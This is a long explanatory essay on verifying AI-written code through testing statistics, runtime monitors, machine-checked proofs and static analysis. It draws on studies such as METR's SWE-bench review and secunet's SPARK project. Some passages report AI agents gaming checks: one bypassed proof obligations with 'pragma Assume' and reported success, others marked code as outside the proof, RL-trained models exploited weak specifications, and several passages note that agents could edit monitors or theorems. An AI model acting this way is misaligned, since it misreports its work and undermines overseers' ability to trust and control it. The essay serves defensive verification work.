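If a function breaks a rule on a fraction f of its inputs, the chance that n independently drawn test inputs all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding the fault is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives an example with a 10% failure rate. Five runs reveal the fault only 41% of the time, and raising that to 99% takes 44 runs.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every test passes. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 for f gives the failure rate at which n passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 passes with no failures, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the function fails on fewer than about 0.1% of inputs.

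If 3,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs find no breach, we can be 95% confident that the function breaks the rule on at most about one input in 1,000. That is a loose bound for a rule the function must never break, because a shop that pays a million refunds a year could still have up to 1,000 breaches. If the function breaks the rule on one input in a million, 3,000 tests have only about a 0.3% chance of finding the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests, which may be practical for a function that runs in a millisecond but not for one that has to wait for a bank's test system.

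The bound also holds only if each case has the same probability in the test as in real use, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Engineers call the probabilities in real use the operational profile. The shop could approximate it by sampling from last year's refund requests, as long as this year's customers behave similarly. Each bound applies to one version of the program, so after an agent changes the function, the shop needs another clean result, preferably on inputs the agent hasn't used to fix its code.

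The inputs must be independent too. Running one customer's request 3,000 times reveals little more than running it once, and near-copies have a milder form of the same problem. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this using 1,840 programming problems, with an average of about 37 incorrect human solutions each. As they added more random tests, the share of incorrect solutions caught levelled off below 100%. They attribute this to correlation, because similar tests tend to catch or miss the same faults. If the average correlation between tests is ρ, n tests are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.01, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 97 independent ones, and adding more tests would never raise that number above 100.

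Good test generators deliberately favour unusual inputs, where faults tend to cluster, such as a refund of exactly 200 euros, an empty order or a request that arrives twice. Keefer notes that property-testing libraries generate duplicates, try values known to cause trouble and search the program's text for constants. A generator that finds 200 in the refund function and tries it will expose a fault at that amount almost at once, while a random sample of real orders might not include such a refund for months. But 3,000 passes on these inputs don't bound the failure rate in real use, because they over-represent unusual cases and may include few ordinary ones.

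Testers can partly recover an estimate of the failure rate in operation by re-weighting their test results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sorts inputs into classes and weights the results by how often each class occurs in operation. Suppose split refunds make up half of the shop's tests but 1% of its real refunds, and the function fails on 4% of split refunds and on nothing else. The raw failure rate is 2%, but the re-weighted estimate is 0.04%. This works only if the shop knows each class's share of real requests and the tests within each class resemble real requests. It is simpler to run two sets of tests, one that searches for faults and one that samples real requests to give the bound.

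An operational profile that is correct during testing can become wrong once people discover a fault. Staff who learn that split refunds escape approval may start splitting them regularly, and a breach that was rare during testing will become common.

### Tests written by AI models

A coding agent often writes both the code and its tests, and it often writes the code first. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that when AI models wrote tests in a conversation that already contained faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When the models saw only the task description, in a fresh session, their tests caught 25%. To collect the faulty code, the study had five models write ten solutions to each task in three sets of programming problems, and kept only solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers. It then removed the most obvious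 faults and kept at most one solution per task, the one that failed the fewest reference tests. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

The models seem to have copied the code's mistakes into their expected answers. Tests written in a fresh session from both the description and the code caught barely more faults than tests written from the code alone, and about 13 percentage points fewer than tests written from the description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question their own tests didn't close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost 7,800 tests when asked to question its work, but they caught fewer faults than the roughly 4,400 it wrote from the description alone. Line coverage would not have revealed the problem, since it was above 95% for every model in both of the main arrangements.

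These percentages come from small benchmark problems, faults chosen for being hard to find, and models that were not the strongest available in 2026, so they don't show how many faults an agent's tests catch in ordinary work. The comparison between the two arrangements is more useful, because the gap appeared with all five models. The shop can easily act on it by having an agent write tests from the policy in a session without access to the code. The software company StrongDM goes further and hides its test scenarios from the agents that write its code.

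Using separate sessions to write the code and the tests doesn't remove the blind spots a model has in both tasks. When Ma and colleagues had AI models write 50 complete tests for each problem, the tests often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect human solutions. They caught every incorrect solution for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests far more easily than they passed the official tests from programming contests.

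Combining example tests and property tests may catch more faults than using either kind alone. Tanaka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds for 16 benchmark solutions with known faults in unusual cases. Each kind caught 11 of the 16 faults, including two that the other missed, so together they caught 13. Sixteen programs are too few to say which kind is better.

Naziri and colleagues supply stronger evidence that AI-written properties can find real faults. They used Agentic-PBT, a set of instructions for a coding agent, which reads a program and its documentation, writes property tests, runs them and revises those that raise false alarms. They tried it on 742 features of ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC and Clang compilers, and reported 180 bugs. The programs' maintainers confirmed 109, rejected three and had not yet responded to the other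 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had independently reported the other 44. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or similar failures. The rest were wrong results that a test can detect only if it specifies what the program should do.

Most of that knowledge came from the programs' documentation, which stated the property behind 78% of the tests, so the work is similar to turning a written policy into tests. According to the manual for ArangoDB, another database, one function replaces all occurrences of a piece of text. An AI-written test compared this function with Python's equivalent and showed that ArangoDB's version returned nothing, instead of an empty string, when given an empty string. The developers merged a fix the day after they confirmed the bug.

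The small number of rejections depends on heavy filtering. In a separate part of the study, the researchers examined 30 raw test failures and judged only nine to be real bugs. Before they submitted the 180 reports, an AI agent discarded failures it classified as false alarms, and the researchers read each remaining candidate. They didn't review the discarded failures, which may include real bugs. A team that used such a tool without similar filtering could expect more false alarms than breaches.

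### When tests and maintainers disagree

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people responsible for it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and submits a code change, which is graded by hidden tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to judge 296 pull requests from five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one.

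The maintainers also judged 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time they accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other and with past decisions, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

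Their reasons fell into three main groups. Some changes didn't solve the problem, and others solved it but broke something else. The tests had missed both kinds of fault. The third group concerned code quality, such as code that was needlessly long or ignored the project's standards. Such standards are often written rules, and a change can break them without affecting any test.

METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after criticism, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers reviewed solutions to old problems without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the proportion may be quite different for current agents. METR's margins of error also leave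 out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on just 47 changes.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the same benchmark that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejected every solution that did the same job under another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

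The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which its model kept failing. Faulty tests would be more common among these than in the benchmark as a whole. If all the other tasks were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR had maintainers review a few changes that the tests had rejected, and found valid changes for only one of 27 problems.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. Many were written to confirm one particular change rather than to define what any correct solution must do. The shop's existing tests were probably written the same way. If one of them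 requires the log to contain the exact words "approved by manager", a function that correctly records the approval in a different format will fail, and an agent may then work on matching the words.

### Blocking breaches in live use

A monitor checks the program while it serves real customers and stops it before it breaks a rule, as the guard on the payment service does for the ceiling rule. For the approval rule, a monitor could keep a list of refunds that a manager has approved. It would halt the function before any payment over 200 euros unless that refund was on the list.

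Some monitors see only the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and can intervene only by halting it. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions, which together make it a safety property. First, each run must obey or break the rule by itself, because the monitor observes only one run. This excludes rules that compare two runs. Second, the monitor can't let a run continue once it has broken the rule, even if a later step could put things right, because the program might stop before that step. Third, the monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't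 make the seller provide it, because the seller may simply stop.

A monitor that can only halt the program also can't enforce some safety properties. One is the rule that the shop pays every approved refund within fourteen days, because the deadline still passes if the monitor halts the refund function. The monitor could warn staff on the thirteenth day, but somebody would still have to make the payment. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Researchers later proved that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

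A monitor of Schneider's kind can't enforce the nationality rule exactly, but it could enforce a stricter one. If the monitor halts the function whenever it tries to read a customer's nationality, the refund amount cannot depend on that field. This would also block a harmless function that reads nationality only to choose the language of an email. Alternatively, the shop could calculate each refund a second time with a different nationality and compare the amounts before paying. Schneider's limit doesn't apply to this check because it uses more than a single run, but one comparison would cover only one other nationality.

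Monitors also have a trusted base. Schneider requires the monitor to see every relevant step, and warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some deep inside it. If the refund function can also issue store credit through a separate service, a monitor on card payments will miss those refunds. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor or its records. The same applies to a coding agent, because an agent with permission to edit the monitor could remove a check that kept blocking its code.

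## Evidence from mathematical proof

After 3,000 passing tests, the refund function may still break the ceiling rule on about one input in a thousand. A proof can rule out every breach because it is derived from the code itself and covers every possible order, not just the ones tested. Tools that check such proofs have existed for decades, but few companies used them because experts had to write the proofs by hand. AI models can now write many of these proofs.

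### How a tool proves code correct

Here is a version of the refund function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. The function adds up the prices of the items a customer has returned, skipping any item that would take the total above what the customer paid. All amounts are in cents.

```
method Refund(paid: int, prices: seq<int>) returns (amount: int)
  requires paid >= 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |prices| ==> prices[k] >= 0
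  ensures 0 <= amount <= paid
{
  amount := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |prices|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |prices|
    invariant 0 <= amount <= paid
  {
    if amount + prices[i] <= paid { amount := amount + prices[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions, which are assumptions the function may make about its inputs. Here, it may assume that neither the payment nor any price is negative. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes. It contains the ceiling rule and forbids negative refunds.

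A customer might return any number of items, so the tool can't follow every possible run of the loop. Instead, it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The important invariant here is that the refund so far is between zero and the amount paid.

From these lines, Dafny generates proof obligations, the logical statements it must prove before it accepts the code:

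1. The invariant holds at the start. The refund is 0 and the payment isn't negative, so 0 ≤ 0 ≤ paid.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. If the function adds a price, it has just checked that the new total is at most the amount paid, and adding a price can't make the total negative. If it skips the item, the refund stays the same.
3. The invariant implies the postcondition once the loop has ended.
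4. The loop does end, and it never tries to read a price beyond the end of the list.

Steps 1 and 2 form a proof by induction that the invariant holds after any number of passes, so the result applies however many items the order contains.

Dafny passes these obligations to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning values that fit the assumptions but make the conclusion false. If the solver reports that none exists, Dafny accepts the obligation. If the programmer had left out the `if` test, the solver could have found a counterexample with a payment of 80 euros and an item priced at 95.

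Dafny can reject a correct program. If the programmer deletes the line `invariant 0 <= amount <= paid`, the function behaves as before, but Dafny rejects it because the tool reasons about a loop only through its invariants. Much of the work of proving programs correct is finding these extra statements.

In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a person or an AI model writes out the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way a program is written affects how hard it is to prove correct. For example, two short programs can find the largest number in a list. One compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows directly from the specification. The other carries a running maximum through the list, and its proof needs a more general statement about every possible starting value.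 When AI models planned the program and proof together, their success rates were 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points higher than with the better of two ordinary methods.

A proof establishes only what the postcondition states. Suppose somebody shortens the refund function's postcondition to the ceiling rule exactly as the shop wrote it, that a refund never exceeds the amount paid. Dafny would then accept this program:

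```
method Refund(paid: int, prices: seq<int>) returns (amount: int)
  requires paid >= 0
  ensures amount <= paid
{
  amount := -5000;
}
```

This function ignores the returned items and sets every refund to minus 50 euros, which a payment system might treat as a charge. If the `ensures` line is also removed, Dafny will accept a function that pays out 1,000 euros more than the customer spent. Dafny would reject both programs if a postcondition required the refund to equal the total price of the returned items whenever that total does not exceed the payment.

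The shop could prove the approval rule by giving the payment function a precondition, `requires amount <= 20000 || approved`. Dafny would then reject any code that might call the function for a larger sum without approval. However, the proof doesn't cover the database that supplies the value of `approved`. For the nationality rule, the shop could prove a property of two copies of the program run together, or write a refund function that has no access to the customer's nationality. No proof about the finished code can establish the process rule.

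### Untrusted authors and small checkers

In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code for safely running programs from strangers. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of the computer's memory. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys this policy, and the receiver's computer checks the proof before running the program. If someone alters the program on the way, it passes the check only if the proof still shows that it obeys the policy.

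The receiver has to trust only the policy and the checker, not the sender. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can take great ingenuity, so the checker can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Li and colleagues point out that the sender can now be an AI model.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), extended this reasoning to code review. For most software, a proof used to cost more than the bugs would. The seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day per line of code. Kleppmann expected AI models to make proofs much cheaper. He argued that their tendency to invent things does little harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as programmers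 don't read the machine code compilers produce.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, made a similar case in February 2026 in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura wants a kernel of a few thousand lines to check proofs, with independent versions in other languages to cross-check it. In de Moura's view, the company that supplies the AI shouldn't also supply the checker, because of the conflict of interest. De Moura also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. An AI model would write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result.

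In both arguments, people still have to get the specification right, and Kleppmann expects most of the difficulty to move to that task. Checking the specification takes less work than checking the code because it is shorter. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) contrasts auditing 5,000 lines of AI-written code with checking a 25-line specification, though these numbers are illustrative, not measured.

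Some projects already leave most of their proofs unread. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents proving the correctness of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The project contains 1.6 million lines of Rocq, eight times as much as the seL4 proof in 2009. The paper treats the contents of most proofs as irrelevant, provided that Rocq accepts them and they establish the intended theorem. An automatic job keeps rechecking the proofs and lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the main theorem depends on.

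De Moura also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true if the theorem is fixed and a sound kernel checks the proof. But an agent that can edit the project's files may be able to change the theorem, or add an assumption that makes it easy to prove, so somebody has to control those files.

### How often AI models find the proofs

Benchmarks for this work differ in how much they give the model. DafnyBench (2024) has 782 working programs with their invariants and other hints removed, and the model must put back enough of them for Dafny to accept each program. The vericoding benchmark (2025) supplies only the formal specifications, of which there are more than 12,000, and the model writes both the programs and the proofs. VeriContest (May 2026) has about 1,000 competition problems in the language Rust. In its proof task, the model receives a specification and a correct program, and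 must prove that the program meets the specification.

Later studies raised the scores on all three: *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Score at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 68% (2024) | 92.7% (June 2026, Breen and colleagues) |
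| Vericoding benchmark, Lean tasks | 27% (2025) | 95.0% on 423 selected tasks (May 2026, Yao) |
| VeriContest, proof task | 13.95% (May 2026) | 100% (October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues) |

Part of the improvement comes from better ways of running the models. Yao gave GPT-5.4 five attempts at each task without extended reasoning or tools, and it solved 24.6%. When the same model could reason at length, build on its earlier attempts and search a library of proved mathematics, it solved 60.3% with a limit of ten calls per task and 95.0% with a limit of 50.

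The two VeriContest scores also come from different set-ups. In May, GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem with Verus, a solver-based tool for Rust. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean with their own tool and allowed Claude Opus 5.5 up to 40 official checks per theorem. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792, usually at the first check. It also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the benchmark's own Verus procedure, so the newer model seems to explain much of the gain.

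Models have done worse on code that resembles ordinary software. In August 2026, Li and colleagues published a benchmark based on 108 real open-source libraries, in which each task covers several connected functions. For example, a program that stores a setting must get the same value back when it looks the setting up. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, 22.2%, with a limit of three hours and $30 per library. That model is older than the one that solved VeriContest, so the figure probably understates what was possible by late 2026.

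Writing the specification has also been harder than these scores suggest. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable VeriContest specification from the plain-language description 48% of the time. It produced the specification, program and proof together for only 5% of the problems.

### Security software in Ada/SPARK

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) tried the approach on software much closer to real products. At secunet, a German security company, AI agents wrote encryption routines, a secure messaging client and the software for several network protocols. The agents worked in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. They ran its proof tool, GNATprove, and revised the code until it passed. A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed specifications, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

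By July 2026, the collection had about 78,000 lines of code, and GNATprove had proved all 49,280 of its obligations, including 5,039 for a data structure that a person had written. For most modules, the proofs showed only that the code was free of run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list or using a variable before it has a value. Only a few components, including some standard encryption routines, had proofs that they computed the right result. The newer encryption schemes, designed to resist quantum computers, had no such proof, and neither did any of the network protocols as a whole.

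The project estimated from one comparison that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labour than writing and proving comparable code by hand. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, while supervising the agents' version took about six hours. Counting the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions lowers the ratio from 40 to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only.

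Several faults got past the proofs. For example, the SSH protocol, which people use to log in to remote computers, creates each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. GNATprove accepted the code because nobody had included the order in the formal specification. The opening exchange between the two computers succeeded because it doesn't use those keys. The error appeared only when the software exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

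Another such fault in the FrodoKEM code was a routine that packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The routine passed every proof obligation and the official test cases for the smallest version, and failed only the test cases for the larger versions. A shop could miss a similar fault by testing its refund function only on small orders.

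In another encryption scheme, the agent couldn't meet some of the proof obligations. It bypassed them with `pragma Assume`, an instruction to accept a statement without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the project banned this use of the instruction. The agent then avoided the obligations by marking many sections of code as outside the proof. The project couldn't ban this marker too, because some sections, such as those that communicate with the operating system, have to be outside the proof. It relied on written rules and human review instead.

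A team that doesn't plan to read the code therefore needs to search for such shortcuts automatically. Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof in which the agent had altered the theorem or relied on axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Breen and colleagues searched for instructions that bypass the proof, checked that the original specification was still there, and used an AI model to look for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it was always true.

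*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a later project that went further. Once reviewers had approved a specification, one program blocked the agents from changing it, and another compared every bypass in the code with an approved list. In the project's tests of its own defences, the proved components stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools let attacks through in six places. These gaps were fixed, but the tools still ran under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

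### A proved program under attack

De Moura's essay describes an experiment in which AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both left the data unchanged. Lean-zip also passed the original library's tests, which is evidence that it compresses data in the right format.

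The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for bugs in lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code had been proved correct, then told the agent to look for flaws. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program 105.8 million times.

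It found two bugs. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program depends on to run. When a program asked to read n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. If n was close to the largest 64-bit integer, the sum wrapped around to about 23. The runtime then tried to read n bytes into that small space, which can overwrite other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026. The runtime belongs to the trusted base, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the bug.

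The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is impressive given how often compression libraries have had them. The proofs may not fully explain this, because Lean's rules prevent many memory errors even in programs with no theorems, and the agent attributed the result to Lean's type system. This kind of fuzzing also mainly detects crashes, so it would have missed most cases in which the program returned the wrong data without crashing.

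Proof tools can have bugs too. Dafny and Verus depend on large solvers, and a solver's answer that no counterexample exists is hard to confirm because there is no example to inspect. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp reports faults in five solvers, including the one Verus uses, Z3, that could make them accept false claims. The project used a modified Z3 that outputs a proof of each answer, and checked these proofs with small programs that agents had written and proved correct. This worked for all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages. But at first, no proof covered the step in which one of the checkers prints its verdict. When the project deliberately swapped two instructions in that step, the altered checker still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The project then extended the proof to cover that step.

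### Proofs of very little

A proof tool may also accept a program because there was hardly anything to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this might happen. They reproduced a system another team published in 2025, in which an AI model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten solutions to each of 164 simple programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions.

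Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a condition or function defined in the separate specification file. Another 3.4% had a postcondition without such a reference, and 94.7% had no postcondition. On two larger sets of problems, the share with such a reference was 2.7% and 2.3%. This is probably because the example that the original system showed the model had no postcondition. It had test cases instead, which Dafny assumed to be true during the proof and left for the program to check when it ran.

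Vempaty and colleagues stress that a proof can be meaningful even if the link is missing. For example, the postcondition `ensures r == 2 * x` is meaningful without mentioning the specification file. A condition that is always true means nothing, even if it has a link. Even without a postcondition, Dafny proves that the program finishes and never reads outside a list. The programs were also mostly right, since 92.6% of all solutions passed the benchmark's basic tests. But for 94.7% of the accepted programs, those tests were the only evidence that the results were correct.

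Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any component without a link to the specification. They used it to produce Rust programs for two sets of problems. Of the programs that passed every proof, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set (124 of 1,080) and 14.8% on the other (229 of 1,545). Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

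The second set of problems came from VeriContest, which also tests each specification on right and wrong answers. Of the 1,316 solutions that passed both the proofs and the hidden tests, only 535 had a specification that also passed these checks. In the other 59%, the code appeared to be right but the specification didn't match the task well enough. If an agent later changed that code, the same proof check might accept a version that gave wrong answers.

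A specification can also leave out speed. Breen and colleagues had AI models solve competition problems in Dafny, and their system proved 75 of the 100 solutions to easy problems correct. After translation to Python, 43 of those 75 ran out of time or memory on the original tests, though none gave a wrong answer. Some of the slowness came from the translation, but the models had also chosen methods that were easy to prove and slow to run. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) found a related problem with 77 textbook algorithms. Dafny accepted 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions, but that share fell to 40% after an AI judge removed those that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

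Models can learn to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models by rewarding programs that Dafny accepted. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to use gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the models revise their work, the share of accepted programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. A company that tells an agent to keep revising its code until Dafny accepts it creates a similar incentive, even without training.

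## Evidence from programs that inspect code and agent logs

Static analysis takes much less preparation than a proof, which needs somebody to write and check a specification for each piece of code. In static analysis, a program examines code without running it and reports the places that seem to break a rule. The same rules can work for thousands of projects, and a scan needs no test inputs, so a team can run one on every pull request. Similar programs can inspect the log of a coding agent's work, which is often the only way to check a rule about how people or agents make software.

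### Patterns, types and imports

The simplest scanners search for patterns. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used ones, Bandit and Semgrep. Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree, which records the program's structure (for example, that a line calls a function with two arguments), and checks the tree against its rules. One rule flags `eval`, a function that runs any text it receives as code. Semgrep works with many languages, and its rules resemble the code they search for. The shop could write a rule that flags any logging call with `card_number` among its arguments.

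Type checks use the kind of value each variable holds. In a strictly typed language, the shop could give card numbers their own type and write a logging function that accepts only ordinary text. The compiler would then reject code that logs a card number directly. A programmer or an agent could still convert the number to text first, so the shop would also need a pattern rule that forbids this conversion outside the payment code.

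Dependency rules state which parts of a program may use which others. A checker reads the import statements at the top of each file and compares them with a list of forbidden combinations. For example, a shop could keep all its payment code in a single module by forbidding every other file from importing the bank's software library. The checker would miss a file that loads the library while the program is running, because no import statement shows it.

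### Following a card number to the log

Suppose an agent writes this code for the refund function:

```
def pay_refund(order, amount):
    card = order.card_number
    label = f"{order.id}/{card}"
    bank.send(card, amount)
    record(label, amount)

def record(label, amount):
    log.info(f"refund {label}: {amount}")
```

The code breaks the card-number rule, but the pattern rule finds nothing because `card_number` never appears in a logging call. Data-flow tracking can find the breach. It starts at a source, here the card-number field, and marks every value that might contain data from it. It marks `card`, and then `label`, because the text of `label` includes `card`. The call to `record` passes the marked text to the second function, which puts it into a message. The message goes to `log.info`, which the shop has listed as a sink, a place marked data must not reach. The analyser reports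 the breach and the path the number took. CodeQL, a more advanced analyser than Bandit, can follow data between functions in this way.

This analysis also covers paths that tests seldom run. If an error handler logs the whole order when the bank is offline, the analyser can find the breach without anyone simulating the outage. But it relies on the lists of sources and sinks. If a developer adds a new logging service and nobody lists it as a sink, the analyser will miss every card number sent there. The shop also has to list functions that make data safe, such as one that hides all but the last four digits, and the analyser treats their output as safe without checking it.

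Data-flow tracking can show that code follows a two-run rule, such as one requiring that two customers who differ only in nationality get the same refund. The code follows this rule if nothing derived from the nationality field can affect the amount. To check this, the analyser has to follow decisions as well as copied data, because a line like `if nationality == "FR": amount = 80` makes the refund depend on nationality without copying anything from that field.

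### Why an analyser that misses nothing raises false alarms

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker, so an analyser that always gives an answer and misses nothing must reject some code that conforms.

Suppose the refund function logs the card number only when the refund is negative, but the calculation before it can never produce a negative amount, so no card number ever reaches the log. To accept this code safely, the analyser must prove that the logging line never runs. It may be able to prove this here, but whenever it can't, it has to raise an alarm or risk missing a real violation.

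Analysers also discard information to stay fast. Interval analysis records only the lowest and highest values each number can take. If a payment is between 0 and 1,000 euros and the function refunds half of it, the refund is between 0 and 500 euros. To check the ceiling rule, the analyser subtracts the refund from the payment and gets a range from −500 to 1,000, because the intervals don't record that the refund depends on the payment. It can't rule out a breach, although the function always obeys the rule. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, ran interval analysis on 174 AI-written programs for controlling a steel mill. For 55% of them, the analysis could not confirm that one of the outputs stayed within its limits, though no test produced a value outside them.

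Popular security scanners raise some false alarms and miss some flaws. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) notes that CodeQL can flag safe code when it treats risky patterns too broadly, and can miss flaws that depend on the exact path the code takes or the values it uses in a run.

### What scanners miss in AI-written code

Lunghi and colleagues measured both kinds of error in November 2026. Three AI models wrote Python programs for three benchmarks, and the researchers ran Semgrep and Bandit on the programs that worked. They compared the alerts with separate evidence of insecurity: security tests for SecEvalPlus, attacks on the running application for BaxBench, and an AI judge's verdicts for RiskyPy. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three.

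| Benchmark | Share of working programs that were insecure | Share of insecure programs that the scanners flagged | Share of flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners missed more than 94% of each model's insecure programs. They caught a far larger share on RiskyPy, but its creators had chosen tasks on which scanners raised alerts, and the scanners also flagged most of the secure programs there. An alert is informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than working programs in general. DeepSeek's flagged programs were slightly less likely to be insecure than its working programs in general on BaxBench, and only slightly more likely on RiskyPy. All three benchmarks use tasks that tend to produce insecure code, so ordinary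 software probably has fewer flaws than the first column suggests.

Semgrep and Bandit rely mainly on patterns, but CodeQL, a more advanced tool, has also missed many flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had people label 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, an older model. Each label covered only the one weakness the task was likely to produce. CodeQL found 34% of the flawed programs and Semgrep found 54%. CodeQL's alerts were correct 67% of the time, compared with 52% for Semgrep's.

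Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tested code that had passed security scans. Of 1,355 Python files from security benchmarks, only some of them AI-written, 654 produced no alert from Bandit or Semgrep. One AI agent looked for flaws in these 654 files, and another tried to exploit each flaw in an isolated environment. The agents confirmed or partly confirmed exploitable flaws in 95 of the files (14.5%). They may have missed others, but many of these files were vulnerable by design, so a clean scan of ordinary code is probably more reliable than this result suggests.

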